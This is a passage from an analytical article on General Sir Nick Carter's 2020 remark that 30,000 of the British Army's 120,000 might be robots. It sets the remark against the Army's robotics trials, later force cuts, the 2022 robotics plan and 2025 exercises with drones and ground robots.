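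The experiment eventually took place during the Covid-19 pandemic, over two weeks at Copehill Down, the Army's mock village on the Plain. Dstl's *Science enables soldiers and aircrew to partner with smart machines* reports that helicopter pilots controlled drones from the cockpit, while tank commanders and soldiers on foot used drones and ground vehicles to find targets among buildings. In one such pairing, Leonardo demonstrated an Army Wildcat helicopter controlling a semi-autonomous drone, according to Janes' *Leonardo demonstrates Wildcat, UAV teaming for UK*. Corporal Liam Fisher of the Yorkshire Regiment called the exercise "a big game of hide and seek" and said that the robots could go where soldiers could not. Dstl published his comments in September 2020, but its announcement gave no figures for the burden on operators, which the Accelerator had set out to assess.

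## The 30,000 robots remark of 2020 and what the Army has done since

As CDS, Carter talked about robots more readily than he had as head of the Army, usually in passing while arguing for new equipment and a longer-term budget. In a television interview in November 2020, he mentioned a figure of 30,000 robots, which several news outlets reported as a forecast.

### Sunrise and sunset

*Chief of the Defence Staff, General Sir Nick Carter's annual RUSI speech*, from December 2019, lists ten features that Carter expected a modernised force to have. They included smaller, faster equipment that an enemy would find hard to detect, vehicles that gave up some armour for mobility, and a mix of manned, unmanned and autonomous platforms. He called these "sunrise" capabilities, and used "sunset" for older equipment that the forces could keep using for a while but that would become too vulnerable in a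 war. He also suggested looking for jobs in which the "ethical application" of artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomy could bring an advantage, though that phrase does not specify what he would rule out.

He was more specific in July 2020, when MPs questioned him about the size of the Army. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Work of the Chief of Defence Staff* (2020) records that Richard Drax, a Conservative MP, asked whether about 72,000 soldiers, in addition to drones and other new equipment, was the minimum Carter would accept. Carter would not promise that. He said nobody yet knew what automation would do for the forces, but it was already possible to link nine supply trucks to one human driver. Such technology, he said, might reduce the number of people needed in jobs away from the front line. He also assured Drax that for the next 10 to 15 years an army would still need mass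 to overwhelm an enemy.

Drax then asked what would happen if an enemy found a way to disable the technology after the Army had given up the people it replaced. Carter replied that the forces would always build in a fallback, and compared it to teaching someone to read a map as well as follow GPS. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the Army can teach map reading to soldiers it already has, but if it has let eight of its nine drivers go, it cannot call on them when the radio link fails.

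Two months later he launched the Integrated Operating Concept, which set out how the forces should compete with and fight other states. Carter said in *Chief of the Defence Staff, General Sir Nick Carter launches the Integrated Operating Concept* that the forces had to move from "an industrial age of platforms to an information age of systems". But he also said that war always involves people and that in the end a soldier has to get close to the enemy, so he was not predicting that machines would fight wars by themselves.

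### The interviews of 8 November 2020

On Remembrance Sunday Carter told Sky News that Britain would have armed forces designed for the 2030s, though not overnight. TweakTown's *UK armed forces boss* reports that he said he could not spell out what this meant, partly because "decisions haven't been taken", but that he was hinting at a different way of measuring what the forces achieved. The Independent's *Thousands of ‘robot soldiers’ could be fighting in British army* reports that he then said he suspected the Army could be 120,000 strong, of which 30,000 "might be robots", and added "who knows?"

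His next sentence got less attention than the 30,000 figure. Gizmodo's *UK Defense Chief Says Army Could Have 30,000 Robots by the 2030s* quotes him as saying that people should open their minds to "numbers not determining what we should be doing" and look at the effect the forces could achieve. He was using the figure to argue that headcount was a poor measure of an army.

He also stressed that he was not setting a target, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Robot soldiers could make up quarter of British army* and Engadget's *UK general says a quarter of the army could be robots*. Both relied on the Guardian's account of the interview, so they count as one source, but the denial is consistent with his "who knows?" remark and his statement that decisions were still to come.

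Later that day he told the BBC's Andrew Marr that warfare would look different in ten years and that there would be robots on the battlefield, as "there already are today". This might change "the manpower mix", he said, and the reserves would matter too. Asked whether the government's defence review would recommend a smaller Army, he said nobody had decided.

The immediate subject of both interviews was money. The forces had expected a multi-year settlement to accompany the review of defence and foreign policy then under way, but because of the pandemic the Treasury had decided on a one-year spending review. Carter told the BBC that he understood the decision but that it made modernisation harder, and on Sky he argued for long-term investment. He was asking for money to modernise, which gave him an incentive to describe an impressive future. This is another reason not to read the 30,000 figure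 as the product of a staff study.

A week earlier, Carleton-Smith had said he wanted teams of humans and machines to be commonplace by 2025, according to The Defense Post's *Quarter of British Soldiers Could Be Robots By 2030s, Top General Says*. He was explaining a "mothership" concept, in which an armoured fighting vehicle would command a team of robots.

### Counting the 120,000

If 30,000 of the 120,000 were robots, 90,000 would be people. The Army had 73,870 troops at the time and a goal of 82,050, according to Guardian figures cited by Gizmodo. On a simple reading, then, the army Carter described would have had about 16,000 more human soldiers than the real one. It would be strange for him to expect that, because the Army had been short of recruits for years.

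More likely, he was counting reservists. In July he had told the House of Commons Defence Committee that he would "far rather talk about an Army of 120,000", meaning everyone who contributed to it, and he had put the reserve at 30,000. Regulars and reservists then totalled about 104,000, so an army with 90,000 people would have been about 14,000 (13%) smaller. But no report of the Sky interview records him saying whether the 120,000 included the reserve, so this remains an inference.

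When Carter spoke of 120,000 to MPs in 2016, and again in July 2020, he meant only people. In November 2020 he gave the same total, but a quarter of it was robots. If he was thinking of the same 120,000, the robots were replacing soldiers he had earlier hoped to have, many of whom the Army had never managed to recruit.

It is also unclear what he would have counted as a robot. The Independent took him to mean both autonomous and remotely controlled machines, which would include the tiny Black Hornet helicopter as well as a driverless lorry. An army could reach 30,000 fairly cheaply by giving small drones to its infantry, and it might need no fewer soldiers afterwards. Thirty thousand machines that each did a soldier's job would be a far more ambitious aim. ITPro's *It's too late to let slip the robodogs of war* made fun of Carter for putting precise figures between "I suspect" and "who knows".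 The complaint is fair, but his vagueness about the number matters less than the lack of a clear definition of a robot.

### Whether the trials lay behind it

Carter said little to suggest that he based the remark on the trials, although he made it two years after Autonomous Warrior and two months after Dstl described the Army's exercise at Copehill Down. The nine trucks he mentioned in July resemble the convoys that Dstl had tested with the US Army, but he did not say where his example came from.

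In the same evidence he called for a return to the experimentation of the 1930s, which he thought was "the last time we did this systematically". By then the Army had been running its warfighting experiments for about ten years, nearly four of them under him. He may have thought these experiments were too small or too loosely designed to count as systematic, which would be a defensible judgement of Autonomous Warrior.

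He also asked for more experimentation in his speeches of September 2020 and March 2021, but named no Army robot trial in either. His examples in the 2019 lecture were a computer simulation and the Tempest combat aircraft. In his last evidence to MPs as CDS, recorded in the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Work of the Chief of Defence Staff* (2021), he said that the Navy's carrier group had been testing how ships, aircraft, satellites and cyber units could share information. His 2020 remark came after the Army's trials, and the officers who ran them shared his hope of getting more combat power without more people, but nothing he said shows that the trials led to the remark.

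### Who fires and who leads

Gizmodo reported that only humans would be able to fire the robots' weapons. That was the ministry's policy, but reports of the two interviews do not quote Carter on this. Gizmodo gave the example of the i9, a drone then in development that carried two shotguns and could fly inside buildings. It used AI to find and identify targets, but a human operator had to decide when it fired.

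The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, objects to weapons that would make this decision themselves. It fears that such weapons would choose who lives and dies, make it easier for governments to go to war, and make tragic mistakes. The first objection does not apply to a remotely controlled i9, but the second does, because a government that risks fewer of its own soldiers may be more willing to fight even if a person pulls the trigger.

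In December 2020, Kenneth Payne, who studies AI and war at King's College London, responded to the remark by asking how so many robots would affect military leadership. He wrote that current AI was closer to an abacus than to the Terminator, and that combat would remain distinctively human for a long time because robots and computers were not good enough. He expected armies to start by putting robots into human platoons and squads.

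He did think that AI would eventually change a great deal. Copying software is much easier than training another pilot, so an army could build large numbers of disposable machines and overwhelm an enemy's defences with them. AI is also fast, and it is good at finding patterns in noisy data, which would make hiding harder. Payne cautioned that swarms still need fuel and that an enemy can deceive some systems with altered images.

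If fighting did become that fast, a machine would have to direct it. Payne used the example of "mosaic warfare", an idea from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In his version, a machine in command at the front picks the mix of weapons it needs from a reserve, without waiting for a human to approve the request. No human leader would be there to inspire soldiers by physical courage. Generals further back would spend more time managing the reserve, and those at the top would have to express their aims in advance, in a form a machine could follow.

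Payne raised a problem about careers that Carter had not mentioned in the interviews. Britain's senior officers learn to lead by commanding soldiers in the field and working their way up. Payne asked what their successors would have learned if machines had taken over the lower levels of command. He called this scenario speculative and "far distant", and it would require far more autonomy than the vehicles on Salisbury Plain had. People who lead the operators of remotely controlled machines still need most of the old skills.

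### More money and fewer soldiers

Carter got his longer settlement within the month, and later put it at about £24.1 billion over four years. In March 2021, after the government had published its plans for spending the money, he spoke at the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank. He said that the right mix of crewed and uncrewed machines "can give you mass" (*Chief of Defence Staff IISS speech*).

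He gave an example from the Royal Air Force, suggesting that by 2030 a formation of eight Typhoon fighters might be replaced by two Typhoons, ten uncrewed Mosquito aircraft and 100 small drones. He said the same thing could happen on land and at sea, but he gave no figures for the Army. It is probably harder on land, because vehicles have to find their way round trees, ditches and buildings that aircraft fly over.

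In the same speech he said fighting in Ukraine and Nagorno-Karabakh had shown that mass could be a weakness, because an enemy who can find a concentrated force can destroy it. Cheap machines that spread out and come together quickly would be one way to have mass without that weakness, if the commander could still control them.

The government's plans also reduced the regular Army to 72,500. They retired the Warrior, although Carter had asked for an upgraded version when he was CGS and had told MPs as late as July 2020 that it would be "a critical capability". At a hearing in November 2021, he defended the decision as a way to free money for the equipment of the 2030s. When an MP there asked him to rate the forces' readiness for the digital challenge out of ten, he said "perhaps 3, gusting 4". One reason was that the forces kept their data in separate compartments and were bad at sharing it.

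Six months after leaving office he was openly uneasy about the cut in soldiers. In the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee's *Defence concepts and capabilities* (2022), he explained that an army has a part that fights and a part that recruits, trains, equips and supplies it. The supporting part can shrink only so far. After that, any further cut falls on the fighting troops. He had designed the Army of 82,000 regulars and 30,000 reservists with this in mind, and thought it was already "finely wired". Going down to 72,500 was a risk that had not "sat comfortably" with him. (He described the cut as nearly 20%, but it was about 12%.)

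He told the peers that the Army probably needed about 80,000 soldiers to provide a division for NATO. He said technology could sometimes make up for numbers, as it had when a smaller American-led force drove Iraq out of Kuwait. He warned against drawing lessons from the war in Ukraine too early, though he thought it probably showed that mass still mattered.

This is compatible with what he said in 2020, when he spoke of the 2030s and told MPs that mass would matter for another 10 to 15 years. But it shows what he thought of the Army losing its soldiers before it had the robots.

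### The Army's plan of 2022

In its 2022 approach to robotics, the British Army aimed to have a light brigade "enhanced" with robots by 2025, brigades with robots built into their structure by 2030, and robots at every level of a division by 2035. It did not say how many robots any of this would take.

The Army defined an enhanced team as one in which machines are added to the existing force as tools for people to use, so the 2025 brigade would have had as many soldiers as before. In an integrated team, people and machines would each have their own tasks, and the machines would need less supervision. In the final stage, machines that outperformed people would need a human only to supervise them. The ministry's doctrine centre had drawn up a similar sequence in 2018, but without dates.

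The Army came close to Carter's remark only in its vision for 2035. It expected that by then the "density of human soldiers" would be falling in favour of small, cheap and plentiful machines. It adopted the principle of "metal before flesh", under which robots would do more of the dull, dirty and dangerous jobs and commanders would be prepared to lose some robots.

The Army was more definite about weapons than Carter had been. It said that commanders would remain wholly accountable for what the machines did, that systems would always have a "safety catch", and that autonomy would never come at the expense of "meaningful human control". But it expected that by the last stage supervision alone would be enough for meaningful control. A person who watches over many fast machines has less chance to stop a mistake than someone who fires a single gun by remote control, so "meaningful human control"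 may mean less in 2035 than it did in 2022.

The Army used the history of the tank to warn that buying robots would not transform it unless it learned to fight differently with them. British tanks of 1916 helped the infantry fight in the way it already fought, and their early success faded. The German army of 1939 built a new way of fighting around its tanks. Power was also a practical obstacle, because robots and their sensors need a lot of electricity, and a machine that uses more of its power for sensing and computing has less endurance. The UK Government's *British Army outlines battlefield of tomorrow* presented the robots together with plans for electric vehicles.

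In April 2022 the Army chose 16 Air Assault Brigade, its airborne rapid reaction force, to be the first robot-enhanced brigade (Stronell, 2022). It was a sensible choice for equipment that has to be light, but a brigade that may have to deploy at short notice has little room for machines that need specialists to maintain them.

### The trials of 2025

By 2025 the Army was making its boldest claims about a different formation, 11 Brigade, which took part that autumn in Forest Guardian, an exercise with Britain's northern European allies. An Army spokesperson said the brigade now used uncrewed systems as its main manoeuvring force and no longer just as support (Rozouvan, 2025, *British Army reveals UASs and UGVs used during Exercise 'Forest Guardian'*). The spokesperson also said the exercise had "proved" that smaller forces with advanced technology could achieve tactical superiority over larger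 conventional ones.

The list of machines that the Army gave Rozouvan has three drones and two ground robots. Five machines can show a brigade what such equipment is good for, but they are a weak basis for proving anything about whole forces, and the spokesperson gave no measurements. The exercise also does not show that the Army had met its aim for 2025, which was to equip a brigade, not just let one try some robots.

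One of the ground robots, the Viking, was still on trial more than three years after Horiba Mira, its maker at the time, demonstrated it on Salisbury Plain in March 2022. The other, ARX Robotics' Gereon, was already in use at the front in Ukraine.

The Gereon also went to Kenya in late 2025, where an anti-tank platoon of the Royal Regiment of Scotland played the enemy in another brigade's exercise. Soldier's *UGVs put to the test* describes how the platoon covered the robot with foliage and sent it up to 10 km ahead to watch the opposing troops through its camera. Captain Nathan McCrae, the platoon's commander, said that the robot took about 40 minutes to get into position, much less than a foot patrol would need. Once hidden, it was very hard to spot. On one mission it found an armoured vehicle and sent the details to headquarters for an attack by a loitering munition, a drone that circles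 until it has a target and then crashes into it.

General Sir Roly Walker, who became CGS in 2024, has planned for a mix of survivable, attritable and consumable equipment. Survivable equipment has to last, attritable equipment is cheap enough to lose, and consumable equipment is used up when it does its job. The Gereon is attritable and the loitering munition is consumable. Walker's categories are based on how readily the Army can accept losing a machine, which is a more useful guide to what to buy than Carter's ratio of robots to soldiers.

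McCrae said he would much rather send the robot into unfamiliar ground than eight soldiers whose welfare he was responsible for. This was the closest the 2025 trials came to what Carter had described, with one machine doing the work of a patrol. But the platoon did not get smaller. Its soldiers took fewer risks and had more time to rest, and someone still had to operate the robot. The soldiers also told the manufacturer what they wanted added to it, because the Army was still deciding what to buy.
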